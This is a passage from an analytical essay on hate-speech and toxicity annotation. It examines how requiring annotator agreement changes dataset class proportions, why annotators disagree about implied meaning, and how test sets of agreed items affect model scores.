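P(both say non-toxic) = (1 − p)² + c × p(1 − p)

For more annotators, one option is the beta-binomial model, which lets p vary from comment to comment. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses it for correlated votes among a language model's repeated answers. It has two parameters, a = p(1 − c)/c and b = (1 − p)(1 − c)/c, and the chance that three annotators all say "toxic" is

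a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × (a + 2)/(a + b + 2)

With p = 0.6 and c = 0.5, a is 0.6 and b is 0.4, so the chance is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.867 = 0.42, about twice the 0.22 for independent annotators. If this correlation applies to the 200 implicitly toxic comments and nothing else changes, the filter leaves:

| | 2 annotators | 3 annotators | 5 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic share | 21% | 20% | 20% |
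| Implicit share of the toxic comments | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| Implicitly toxic comments removed | 48 | 72 | 98 |
| Implicitly toxic comments kept as "non-toxic" | 56 | 45 | 34 |

Requiring full agreement removes about half as many implicitly toxic comments when annotators think alike. But these annotators also agree on more wrong labels, as in the earlier example of shared mistakes. With five annotators, all five label 34 implicitly toxic comments as harmless, instead of about 2.

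### Class proportions in real datasets

Some of the clearest evidence comes from Twitter datasets that predate today's language models. The detectors trained on them are obsolete, but the annotators' votes still show which tweets a full-agreement requirement would remove.

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, sampled tweets containing terms from a list of hate speech vocabulary. At least three online workers labelled each tweet as hate speech, as offensive but not hateful, or as neither. By majority vote, 5% were hate speech, but workers were unanimous about only 1.3%. Both figures are shares of all the tweets, including those without a majority or without unanimity. Recalculated as shares of the tweets that received a label under each rule, they become:

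| | Share by majority vote | Share if unanimous | Tweets that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5.1% | 2.0% | 26% |
| Offensive | 77.9% | 80.2% | 70% |
| Neither | 17.0% | 17.9% | 71% |

Requiring unanimity removes about three quarters of the hate speech and less than a third of everything else. The other two classes shrink at nearly the same rate, so the ratio between them barely changes. Readers could not have inferred the uneven loss from the 92% agreement score that the labelling company reported.

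Some of that hate speech is worth removing. Davidson and colleagues found tweets that workers had probably mislabelled as hateful, such as one that used a curse word about curiosity and one that objected to a football team's racist name. They suspect that workers skimmed these tweets for offensive words. A unanimity rule would remove such a tweet if one worker had labelled it correctly.

Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, could check this kind of benefit, because two groups labelled the same 6,909 tweets. The "experts" were feminist and anti-racist activists, and the amateurs were online workers hired without any selection. The table shows the shares of the labels:

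| | Racism | Sexism | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.41% | 13.08% | 0.70% | 84.19% |
| Amateurs, majority vote | 5.80% | 19.00% | 1.50% | 71.94% |
| Amateurs, full agreement | 0.69% | 14.02% | 0.11% | 85.15% |

The amateurs labeled far more tweets as racist than the experts did. Keeping only the tweets on which all the amateurs agreed brought the proportions of labels close to the experts' and raised kappa between amateurs and experts from 0.34 to 0.70. This is good evidence for the filter when annotators have little training and tend to over-report.

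But the filter also reduced some categories too far compared with the experts' figure for each. The share of racist tweets fell to half that figure, and the share of tweets that were both racist and sexist fell to about a sixth. Similar proportions do not prove that the labels are right, and the higher kappa covers only the tweets that all the amateurs agreed on, where experts would be more likely to agree with anyone. Waseem suggests having experts concentrate on the tweets amateurs disagree on, which would save expert time without discarding those tweets.

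Requiring full agreement also shifted the dataset in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) toward non-offensive tweets. By majority vote, 69% of the tweets were non-offensive, compared with 81% of those with unanimous labels.

### The number of labels matters

More recent work shows that the result can depend on how finely the labels divide toxic comments. HateXplain is an English dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three online workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, counted how often the workers disagreed in each class of its test set. Their counts give these proportions:

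| | Majority vote | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 594 (31%) | 294 (30%) |
| Offensive | 548 (28%) | 176 (18%) |
| Normal | 782 (41%) | 504 (52%) |
| Total | 1,924 | 974 |

(The paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892, slightly less than these counts add up to.)

Here the share of hate speech hardly changes, but the offensive class loses about two thirds of its posts. That class is between the other two, so workers can dispute an offensive post either as too mild to be offensive or as bad enough to be hateful.

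All three workers considered 405 of the 950 disputed posts toxic and disagreed only about whether they were hateful or offensive. If the researchers had merged those two labels before filtering, all 405 would have stayed. The filter would then have kept 77% of the toxic posts and 64% of the normal ones, and the toxic share would have risen from 59% to 63%. Filtering the same judgements with three labels lowers the toxic share from 59% to 48%.

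Chen and Wang required agreement on four labels, so they discarded any comment that both experts found toxic but that one thought was aimed at women and the other at men. A dataset builder who needs only a toxic/non-toxic distinction should therefore merge the labels into those two before filtering.

HateXplain has three annotators per post, and adding annotators would leave fewer posts with full agreement. For *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) relabelled 100 HateXplain posts themselves. Two annotators agreed on 81% of the posts, and all five agreed on 56%.

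Filtering can also have a mild effect. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) studies how language models assign responsibility and blame. Two experts labelled 8,800 questions in English and Chinese, and the study removed the 1,161 (13%) on which they differed. The label frequencies changed, but the broad make-up of the set stayed similar. The paper reports the distributions before and after filtering, so readers don't have to reconstruct the change, as they do with Chen and Wang's counts.

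### Which implicit comments go first

*Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021) introduced one of the best-known datasets of implicit hate. The team collected tweets from the accounts of American hate groups, then used a classifier and lists of slurs to remove the openly hateful ones. Three online workers, who had passed a short test, labelled each remaining tweet as explicit hate, implicit hate or not hateful. At least two workers agreed on 95.3% of the tweets, but all three agreed on only 45.6%. Requiring unanimity would have cut the dataset from about 19,100 tweets to about 9,100. If there were only two labels and every tweet split readers roughly three to one, three independent readers would all agree about this often.

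ElSherief and colleagues later had three trained research assistants sort the 4,909 tweets labelled "implicit hate" into finer categories. The assistants rejected 756 of them (15%) as not hateful, so some of the majority labels were probably wrong. But requiring unanimity would have been a wasteful way to find those errors. If it had removed half of the 4,909 tweets, including all 756, it would also have discarded about 1,700 that the assistants accepted as hateful.

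*Latent Hatred*'s totals do not show which kinds of implicit hate workers disagreed about most. Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *ParsHate*, provide such a breakdown for 10,000 Persian tweets. Three native speakers labelled every tweet under detailed guidelines and also recorded how each implicitly hateful tweet conveyed its meaning:

| How the tweet implies hate | Share of implicit hate | Fleiss' kappa | Cases with disagreement |
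|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural or historical reference | 48% | 0.43 | 38% |
| Sarcasm or figurative language | 36% | 0.55 | 27% |
| Other indirect means | 16% | 0.58 | 22% |

One of the tweets says that some people had better not talk about religion any more, now that they hug Chávez's mother. It looks like a vague complaint unless the reader knows that Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, caused a religious controversy by embracing Hugo Chávez's mother at her son's funeral. By contrast, a tweet saying that certain people "aren't Iranian" and work for the government that filters the internet gives readers most of what they need to understand it.

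According to Bokaei and colleagues, annotators disagreed about references mainly because only some of them recognised the allusion. When a tweet was sarcastic, they disagreed about whether it was hateful or only critical. All three annotators were women aged 25 to 35 with graduate degrees who had lived in Iran for over twenty years. In a more varied group, even fewer allusions would probably have been familiar to everyone.

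Requiring full agreement would remove nearly a third of the implicitly hateful tweets in *ParsHate*. The share with a cultural reference would fall modestly, from 48% to 43%. Only 7% of the dataset's hateful tweets are implicit, or roughly 220, and about 150 of these would remain. About 65 of those would have a cultural reference, and the smallest category would have fewer than 30 tweets. With so few examples, a researcher could hardly measure how well a model handles each category.

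Bokaei and colleagues also report that 16% of implicitly hateful tweets needed adjudication because a majority vote could not settle them, compared with 6% of explicitly hateful ones. A full-agreement filter would remove more tweets than this, since it would also exclude those on which one annotator was outvoted.

### When explicit hate is harder to agree on

In *Deciphering Implicit Hate* (Botelho, Vidgen and Hale, 2021), by contrast, annotators agreed more often about implicit hate than about explicit hate, which surprised the researchers. The study used 5,000 tweets that combined text with an image. Two annotators with at least four weeks of training labelled each tweet, and an expert settled disagreements.

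They offer two explanations. First, they had expected trouble with implicit hate, so they gave it more space in the guidelines. Second, an explicit slur isn't always hateful, because members of a group may use it about themselves ("reclaimed" language). Annotators often could not tell who had written a tweet.

Both explanations are plausible, and both count against the invented example's assumption that nearly everyone agrees about explicit toxicity. If experts recognised explicit toxicity 70% of the time and implicit toxicity 80% of the time, keeping only the comments that two annotators both recognised as toxic would raise the implicit share of toxic comments from 67% to 72%. However, the finding concerns whether annotators agreed that hate was implicit, not whether they agreed on the technique, such as a coded term or a false factual claim.

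The hateful class as a whole would still have shrunk. The table combines the researchers' agreement rates with their final class sizes:

| | Tweets | Initial agreement | Share of all tweets | Share of agreed tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the other labels | 2,671 | 68.8% | 53% | 75% |
| Hateful | 1,850 | 29% | 37% | 22% |
| Reclaimed | 366 | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| Counterspeech | 113 | 15% | 2% | 1% |

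Requiring full agreement would leave only about 17 counterspeech tweets (replies that challenge hate or support its targets) and about 51 tweets that use reclaimed slurs. A detector needs these examples to learn that a tweet can contain a slur or discuss hate and still be harmless.

The way the researchers counted agreement probably exaggerates the loss. The rates in the table imply that annotators agreed on 49% of all tweets. This matches the share with no disagreement on any of three questions: the main label, whether the text or the image conveyed it, and whether hate was explicit or implicit. The last two questions did not apply to tweets in the "none" class, so annotators had fewer chances to disagree about those tweets. On the main label alone, they agreed on 54% of the test tweets. Requiring agreement on several questions at once will remove more of whichever class has the most questions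 to answer.

### Filters that count annotators

Other rules can change the proportions even more. Civil Comments contains about two million comments posted on an online commenting platform between 2015 and 2017. In *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024) kept only the comments with at least ten annotators, to train a model to predict disagreement. The toxic share rose from 7.93% to 38.52%, although the rule was not based on toxicity or agreement.

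The reason is that toxic comments had more annotators. Arhin and colleagues broke down about 1.8 million of the comments by the number of people who labelled them:

| Annotators | Comments | Toxic share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,185,412 | 0.3% |
| 5–10 | 542,226 | 11% |
| 51–75 | 54,084 | 72% |
| 76–100 | 14,561 | 85% |

About 44% of the toxic comments have more than 50 annotators, compared with 1% of the non-toxic ones, possibly because the organisers showed more people the comments that already looked suspicious. A full-agreement filter would remove most of these heavily labelled comments, even where nearly all the annotators agreed, because each extra annotator is another chance for someone to disagree. A comment that 95% of readers find toxic would pass the filter 81% of the time with four annotators, but only 7% of the time with 51. A rule that required 90% agreement would keep many of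 the heavily labelled comments.

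## Whether disagreement about implied meaning is error or a second valid reading

How much a dataset loses from a full-agreement filter depends on why the annotators disagreed. If one of Chen and Wang's experts clicked the wrong label on a comment that both considered toxic, dropping it loses little, because the dataset still contains plenty of comments like it. If both experts read the comment carefully and understood it differently, the filter removes a kind of comment that the remaining ones don't represent. Chen and Wang did not publish the reasons for the experts' 903 disagreements, but other researchers have tried to sort similar disagreements into mistakes and valid readings.

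### Six sources of disagreement

- **Slips.** Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, give the example of a harmless tweet about art that an online worker labelled offensive.
- **Unclear guidelines.** Annotators may disagree about whether "Gun control is stupid" attacks a group of people. Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, settled this with a rule that attacks on a policy don't count but attacks on its supporters do.
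- **Missing context.** Another tweet in that dataset congratulates a "girl" on her "Great Gun Control" and steady hand. Five annotators with a background in linguistics saw it without the thread it came from. Some found it harmless, some thought it abused a group, and some thought it abused someone else.
- **Unequal cultural knowledge.** Only readers who remember Ahmadinejad embracing Chávez's mother can see what the Persian tweet about it implies.
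- **Different values.** Two people can understand a tweet that calls Black Lives Matter a terrorist organisation in exactly the same way, and still disagree about whether it is offensive.
- **Real ambiguity.** "Oh, that's just perfect" may be praise or sarcasm. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use it to illustrate a text that the same person might label differently on different days.

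Disagreements caused by slips or unclear guidelines involve mistakes in the ordinary sense, but those caused by different values or real ambiguity don't. Disagreements caused by gaps in context or knowledge are harder to classify. An annotator who doesn't recognise the allusion to Chávez has misunderstood the tweet, but many other readers will misunderstand it in the same way.

### How common mistakes are

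Sandri and colleagues estimated how often each cause occurs. A linguist examined 2,574 tweets on which the online workers hired by Leonardelli and colleagues had disagreed, and assigned each a likely cause:

| Main cause | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (personal views, reactions to swearing or threats) | 1,699 | 66% |
| Ambiguity (sarcasm, metaphor, wordplay and so on) | 503 | 20% |
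| Missing information | 360 | 14% |
| Carelessness | 12 | 0.5% |

The last figure is best read as a minimum, because the workers had passed strict quality checks and the linguist counted only obviously wrong labels as careless. A literal reading of a sarcastic tweet would be classed as "ambiguity", although many people would call it a mistake. The linguist also had to guess at the workers' reasons. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that the scheme infers an annotator's bias from the text, for example from a divisive topic. A second linguist who classified 200 of the tweets reached a kappa of only 0.59 with the first, and about 40% of all the tweets had more than one likely cause of disagreement.

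*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a less extreme estimate from an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between chatbots' answers. Annotators disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and the analysis attributed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements purely to error.

*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) offers evidence on the other side. A new detector's answers conflicted with HateXplain's labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed those posts and judged 335 of the labels (56%) to be problematic. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group. But the review covered only the detector's apparent errors, so it doesn't measure how common such labels are in the rest of the data. Its findings also made the detector look better.

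The reviewers also counted inconsistent decisions between "offensive" and "hate speech" as labelling problems. Muhumuza and colleagues interpret disagreement at this boundary as a difference in values, because annotators have different thresholds for harm. Which interpretation is right depends on whether the guidelines gave annotators a threshold to apply, so counting the disputed posts can't settle it.

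### Three accounts of the same comment

A toxicity label says nothing about what an annotator thought a comment implied. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026), in *ToxiREX*, therefore asked annotators to describe the implication. Their test set contains nearly 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages, from threads that GPT-4o had picked out as probably toxic. Three people annotated each language: researchers for English and Dutch, and students for Arabic, German, Spanish and Turkish. They saw each comment in its thread and answered a series of questions:

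1. Might the comment be toxic, or is it a reply that argues against the previous comment?
2. If it might be toxic, is that only because of rude words?
3. If not, what is its main toxic message, in one sentence?
4. Who is the message about, and does it compare them with anyone else?
5. Does it concern their situation, their nature or their behaviour? Is it positive or negative, and does it refer to the past, present or future?
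6. How strongly do the writer, the general public and an expert seem to believe the message or want it to be true?

Software combined the answers to questions 4 and 5 into a standard sentence, such as "Ukrainians have negative behavior".

Seeing the thread did not remove the disagreement. Adding up the votes for all six languages gives:

| Annotators who said yes | Might be toxic | Has a toxic message, stated or implied |
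|---|---|---|
| None | 979 | 1,708 |
| One | 613 | 613 |
| Two | 614 | 369 |
| All three | 690 | 206 |

Requiring full agreement on the toxicity question would remove 42% of the comments. Requiring it on the toxic message would remove a much larger share of the comments most relevant here, those in which at least one annotator found such a message. All three annotators found one in only 206 of these 1,188 comments (17%).

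The three English annotators then reviewed their own disagreements. They first corrected their mistakes, with the other two people's answers in front of them. They then sorted the differences into types, using majority votes and discussion, and finally compared the standard sentences to classify each comment as a whole. The review covered 47 comments in which all three had found a toxic message. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

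| How the three descriptions compared | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical from the start | 2 | 4% |
| Different only because of mistakes | 3 | 6% |
| All correct at once ("orthogonal"), in some cases after correcting a mistake | 15 | 32% |
| Different but defensible ("subjective"), at least in part | 17 | 36% |
| Fundamentally different ("disjunct"), at least in part | 10 | 21% |

In one orthogonal case, a comment about the 2023 earthquake in Turkey accuses President Erdoğan of abandoning secularism and asks whether God is punishing the country. One annotator described harm to Muslim Turks, and the others described bad behaviour by Erdoğan or his government. The comment mentions both, so nobody was wrong. In a disjunct case, a commenter equates the left-wing Antifa movement with the far-right Proud Boys and suggests locking them in one cell to fight it out. The annotators couldn't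 agree whether the comment implied that Antifa would suffer, that both groups would suffer, or that both would behave badly.

A filter that required identical descriptions would keep only 2 of the 47 comments, although the annotators attributed only 3 of the 45 differences to mistakes alone. Mistakes contributed to at least 10 of the 45 and possibly as many as 23. The exact number is unclear because the published categories combine several causes. On the narrower question of whether a message was positive, negative or neutral, about half of the disagreements were mistakes.

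All 47 comments in the review would pass a filter like Chen and Wang's, which compares only toxicity labels, because the annotators had already agreed that each comment conveyed something toxic. The review did not cover another 219 English comments in which only one or two annotators found a toxic message. It therefore can't show how many disputes about whether a comment is toxic come from mistakes, but it does show how much annotators can disagree about what a comment implies even when they agree that it is toxic.

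The three reviewers were also judging their own answers. Calling a colleague's answer "subjective" is easier than calling it wrong, and it lets a reviewer still treat their own answer as valid. None of them was a native English speaker, so they may have accepted some readings that a native speaker would have ruled out.

### Judging one's own explanations and other people's

A different experiment gives some idea of how lenient self-review is. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The annotators could choose more than one label for each of 500 items, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who had written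 it.

| | At first | Accepted by the person who wrote it | Accepted by most of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 (89%) | 1,601 (83%) |
| Different labels per item | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

If each item has one label that everyone can accept, the items started with an average of 0.76 extra labels. About two thirds of these remained when annotators judged their own explanations, but only a little over a third when other annotators judged them. By this rough measure, between one third and nearly two thirds of the variation was error, depending on who judged the explanations.

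The stricter figure isn't necessarily better, because three colleagues can outvote a sound minority reading. They can also accept an unsound one. One item states that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and asks whether it can cost as much as $5. An annotator called this a contradiction because the text gives the price in cents. Two of the other three accepted this explanation, but the annotator who wrote it later rejected it, presumably because a minimum price doesn't limit the maximum.

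In a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues of labels for what follows from a sentence, unpopular labels were often not mistakes. They ranked the labels by how few of 100 online workers had chosen them in an earlier study. The annotators themselves had withdrawn only 35 of the 100 least-chosen labels. This counts against treating an outvoted annotator as wrong, although questions about what follows from a sentence are more rule-bound than questions about insults, and the items came from a set on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

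Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data with a model that separates what an annotator believes from how reliably they express it. An annotator's intended reading of an item is the shared reading plus a stable personal difference:

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is how people in general read item j, and δᵢⱼ is how annotator i's reading differs from that. The label also depends on the item's difficulty and the annotator's general habits and momentary lapses. If δ is zero for everyone, all disagreement is error. Otherwise, some annotators are accurately reporting different readings.

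When Chew and colleagues treated the consensus label as the truth, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error. Ambiguous items had about a third lower odds of an error than other items when the standard was instead each annotator's own later verdict. Part of the ninefold increase comes from their method, because they used the annotators' labels to decide which items were ambiguous. But the reversal suggests that annotators often stood by answers that were wrong by the consensus standard.

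Chen and Wang could have run a small version of this test by having both experts relabel a sample of the disputed pairs a month later. If the experts had repeated their original labels, that would have suggested two readings, while changed labels would have suggested slips or ambiguity.

### Beliefs that predict a label

Careless mistakes should have little to do with an annotator's opinions, but *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) found that toxicity ratings are closely tied to those opinions. In the study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and then answered questions about their beliefs. Five of the posts, such as "Where is white history month?", were hostile to Black people without using slurs.

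People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to rate these five posts as racist. The correlation was −0.57, so the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in ratings. Support for unrestricted offensive speech (−0.47) and conservative politics (−0.44) were also associated with lower racism ratings, while believing that hate speech does harm was associated with higher ones (0.53). Race mattered less: Black participants gave the posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.59 for white participants. In a second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, beliefs had similar but weaker effects.

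So at least some disagreement about toxicity is systematic, but that doesn't make every reading valid. Someone who denies that racial inequality exists may miss the insult in the question about white history month, and a critic could fairly call this a failure of understanding rather than a difference in values. A correlation can't establish which description is right, but it does show that the choice of annotators affects which posts pass a full-agreement filter.

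*Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, which is closer in topic to Chen and Wang's work, introduces FEMHATE, a set of 400 assertions that target women. Women and men judged how hateful each assertion was and whether they agreed with it. The two groups were consistent about extreme cases, so even a mixed panel would probably keep those. Judgements of hatefulness were also closely tied to agreement with the assertion, and assertions counted as hateful only if few people agreed with them. An annotator who thinks women marry for money may therefore see a comment implying this as a plain observation, even after working out what it implies.

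### What the writer meant and what readers understood

Even if every reader agrees, the writer may have meant something else. Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *iSarcasm*, tested this by asking Twitter users for one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had written, and for an explanation of the sarcasm. One user thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing. The author had berated the user and accused them of lying about their travel plans, which a stranger could hardly guess from the tweet.

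Three outside readers then labelled each tweet in the test set, and the majority decided:

| | Readers saw sarcasm | Readers saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Writer meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Writer did not | 50 | 322 |

Oprea and Magdy had readers label tweets for sarcasm, choosing readers of the same gender and country to reduce cultural differences. The readers' majority labels missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were not meant that way. Kappa between pairs of readers was only 0.36 to 0.39. Unanimous labels might match the writers' intentions more often, but no number of readers can recover a meaning that depends on something only the writer knows.

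Researchers can't easily ask the writers of toxic comments what they meant, because someone accused of an insult has a reason to deny it. A toxicity label also shouldn't always record intention. In their position paper, Schouten and colleagues distinguish definitions of toxicity based on the writer's intention, the effect on readers, the words used and the meaning conveyed. They prefer definitions based on meaning, partly because intention and effect are harder to infer from a text.

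Whether a disagreement counts as an error depends on whether the label records the speaker's intention, the effect on the annotator, or the meaning conveyed. Two annotators might disagree about a stranger's joke about warning the pedestrians. If the label records whether the stranger meant to put women down, one of them is wrong. If it records how the joke affected them, both can be right. If it records the meaning conveyed, both readings may be defensible, since the words and the context fit either one.

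Annotators can agree and still be wrong about what a writer meant. The person who defended mama's boys may have meant only to defend them. If so, both of Chen and Wang's experts misjudged the writer's intention, even if they were right about the way many women would take the comment.

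## Whether test sets of agreed items misstate what models can do

Models usually make more mistakes on contested comments than on agreed ones, so removing contested comments from a test set raises scores. Some of these apparent mistakes come from the labels rather than the models, so many researchers are only partly right when they conclude that tests made of agreed items overstate what models can do.

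### Scores at three levels of agreement

Leonardelli and colleagues built their dataset to measure this effect. They collected English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter, and had five classifiers label them. To get enough contested tweets, they chose equal numbers with classifier votes of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. Five American online workers then judged whether each of 10,753 tweets was offensive. The workers were unanimous on 42% of the tweets, split 4–1 on 29% and 3–2 on 28%.

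For the experiments, each level of agreement had the same number of tweets, half of them offensive, so class balance could not explain any difference. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on different levels and tested it on a mixture of all three. They also repeated some runs with random labels on the 3–2 tweets:

| Training tweets | Number | F1 | F1 with random labels on the 3–2 tweets |
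|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 900 | 0.746 | – |
| 4–1 | 900 | 0.734 | – |
| 3–2 | 900 | 0.639 | 0.505 |
| Unanimous and 4–1 | 1,800 | 0.755 | – |
| All three levels | 2,700 | 0.745 | 0.719 |

Training on 900 unanimous tweets worked as well as training on all 2,700. Tweets on which annotators split 3–2 were poor training data, but their majority labels were clearly better than random ones. Leonardelli and colleagues take this as evidence against Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, who compared labeling hard items to flipping coins. The result rules out fair coins, but that comparison allowed for biased coins, and the majority of five biased coin flips would also be a useful label.

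The next table separates the test tweets by agreement:

| Training tweets | Tested on unanimous | Tested on 4–1 | Tested on 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and 4–1 (1,800) | 0.860 | 0.768 | 0.574 |
| Unanimous (900) | 0.847 | 0.763 | 0.552 |
| 3–2 (900) | 0.662 | 0.639 | 0.567 |

The best classifier's F1 fell from 0.860 on unanimous tweets to 0.574 on the most contested ones, where guessing would score about 0.5. With 900 training tweets in each case, training on contested tweets raised F1 on other contested tweets only from 0.552 to 0.567, and lowered F1 on unanimous tweets by more than 18 points.

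### A competition with mostly clear tweets

The same paper examines OffensEval 2020, a competition where most systems for detecting offensive English tweets had an F1 above 0.90. Leonardelli and colleagues suspected that the test set contained few contested tweets, so they had five workers relabel 1,173 of its tweets (30%). The workers were unanimous on 76% of these and split 3–2 on only 10%. Across 81 of the 85 submissions, the average F1 was 0.915 on unanimous tweets, 0.817 on 4–1 tweets and 0.656 on 3–2 tweets. The high overall scores therefore depended heavily on the large share of clear cases.

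That number may have been realistic. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated how workers would have judged the 400,000 tweets from which they drew their own sample, and got a similar result, with 69% unanimous and 12% split 3–2. But their estimates imply that workers would be unanimous about 74% of the non-offensive tweets and only 30% of the offensive ones. A test set of agreed tweets could therefore look much like Twitter as a whole and still leave out most of the offensive tweets a detector has to find.

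### The gap in newer studies

Muhumuza and colleagues found that three models were about 80% accurate on HateXplain posts with unanimous labels and 55–58% accurate on disputed ones. Overall accuracy was 69–70%, so keeping only the unanimous posts would have raised the reported scores by about ten points.

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, tested how well models detect sexism, using 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist. The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, a current model, and two small models trained for the task. The three models were wrong on 30–45% of the comments the annotators disagreed on and 9–23% of the unanimous ones.

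GPT-5.6 Terra and the better of the small models had similar macro F1 scores (0.80 and 0.77) but made opposite errors. GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag harmless remarks about gender, such as religious advice on modesty, while the small models missed implied sexism. These tendencies appeared even on unanimous comments. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 93% of the comments that all three annotators called sexist, compared with about 79% for the small models, but it also flagged more of those that no annotator called sexist. It flagged more than half of the comments that only one annotator had called sexist. A test set of agreed comments would have shown the direction of the errors but left out the comments where they were most frequent.

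### How much of the gap comes from the labels

Suppose 60% of all readers find a comment toxic, and five of them label it. The chance that at least three say "toxic" is

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.68

A model that always gives the majority's reading would therefore match the label on only 68% of such comments. The other 32% would count as errors, although the model had correctly identified what most readers think. With 100 annotators instead of five, it would match about 97%.

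*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) collected 100 new judgements on each of a set of items that originally had five. In one extreme case, three of the five original annotators had said that the second sentence of a pair followed from the first, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose the label that had lost the original vote.

This effect is strongest on the items that count as contested. Suppose readers' views are spread evenly, so that comments which 10% of readers find toxic are as common as comments which 50% or 90% do. The table compares a model that always gives the majority's reading with the results above:

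| Annotators' votes | Model that always gives the majority's reading (accuracy) | Best BERT classifier (F1) | OffensEval systems (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 98% | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 89% | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 66% | 0.574 | 0.656 |

The ideal model's score falls 33 points between the top and bottom rows, which is more than either set of real systems lost. So a falling score doesn't by itself show that a model handles contested comments less well.

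The classifier itself was probably also weaker on tweets that divided annotators. Half of the BERT test tweets were offensive, so guessing would score about 0.5, and F1 can be compared roughly with accuracy. The classifier achieved 74% of the possible improvement over guessing on unanimous tweets, 69% on 4–1 tweets and 47% on 3–2 tweets. These figures depend on the assumed spread of views, but they suggest that the labels caused much of the drop and the classifier caused the rest.

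When the 1,173 OffensEval tweets were relabelled, the new majority label differed from the official one on 75 of them. Half of those 75 were among the 113 tweets with a 3–2 split, so the two sets of human labels agreed on only about two thirds of the 113. An F1 of 0.656 on those tweets is therefore weak evidence against the systems.

With three annotators and the same even spread of views, the ideal model would be wrong on 31% of contested comments and 6% of unanimous ones. Much of the 30–45% error rate that Bazaid and Zubiaga found on contested comments could therefore come from having only three votes per comment.

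*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) treats disagreement among five annotators as a valid measure of an item's difficulty, because a language model matched the most common label more often when more annotators had chosen it. But an ideal model would produce the same pattern, so it can't show that the items with more disagreement were harder to understand.

A model can agree with annotators more than they agree with one another, although researchers sometimes assume it can't. If 60% of readers find a comment toxic, two random readers agree about it 52% of the time, but a model that answers "toxic" agrees with a random reader 60% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, simulated two inconsistent annotators whose F1 against each other averaged 0.58. A model trained on labels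 from both scored 0.67 against them because it always gave the more likely answer. A model that scores higher than human agreement may therefore only be more consistent than people.

### Scoring a model against every annotator

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, wanted scores to show how many people would accept a model's decisions. They compared each decision with every annotator's opinion instead of with a majority label. To avoid counting slips as opinions, they estimated how often annotators depart from the label they would usually give, a probability they call p. Someone who labels the same item twice will give two different answers with probability

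r = 2p(1 − p)

Researchers can show annotators some items twice, measure how often they contradict themselves (r), and use that to calculate the chance that any one label is a slip (p). Among toxicity comments where 55–60% of annotators chose the majority label, people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, so p was about 0.18. Correcting for the expected slips changes a 6–4 split to about 65% to 35%, so most of the disagreement remains.

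Gordon and colleagues applied this to the Civil Comments data. Their main measure was ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random non-toxic one. The best published model had a score of 0.95. The paper's abstract describes this as "corrected" to 0.73, but 0.73 is not that model's new score. It belongs to an imaginary "oracle" that always knows the majority label:

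| | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, against majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle, against individual opinions | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Real model, against majority labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Real model, against individual opinions | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

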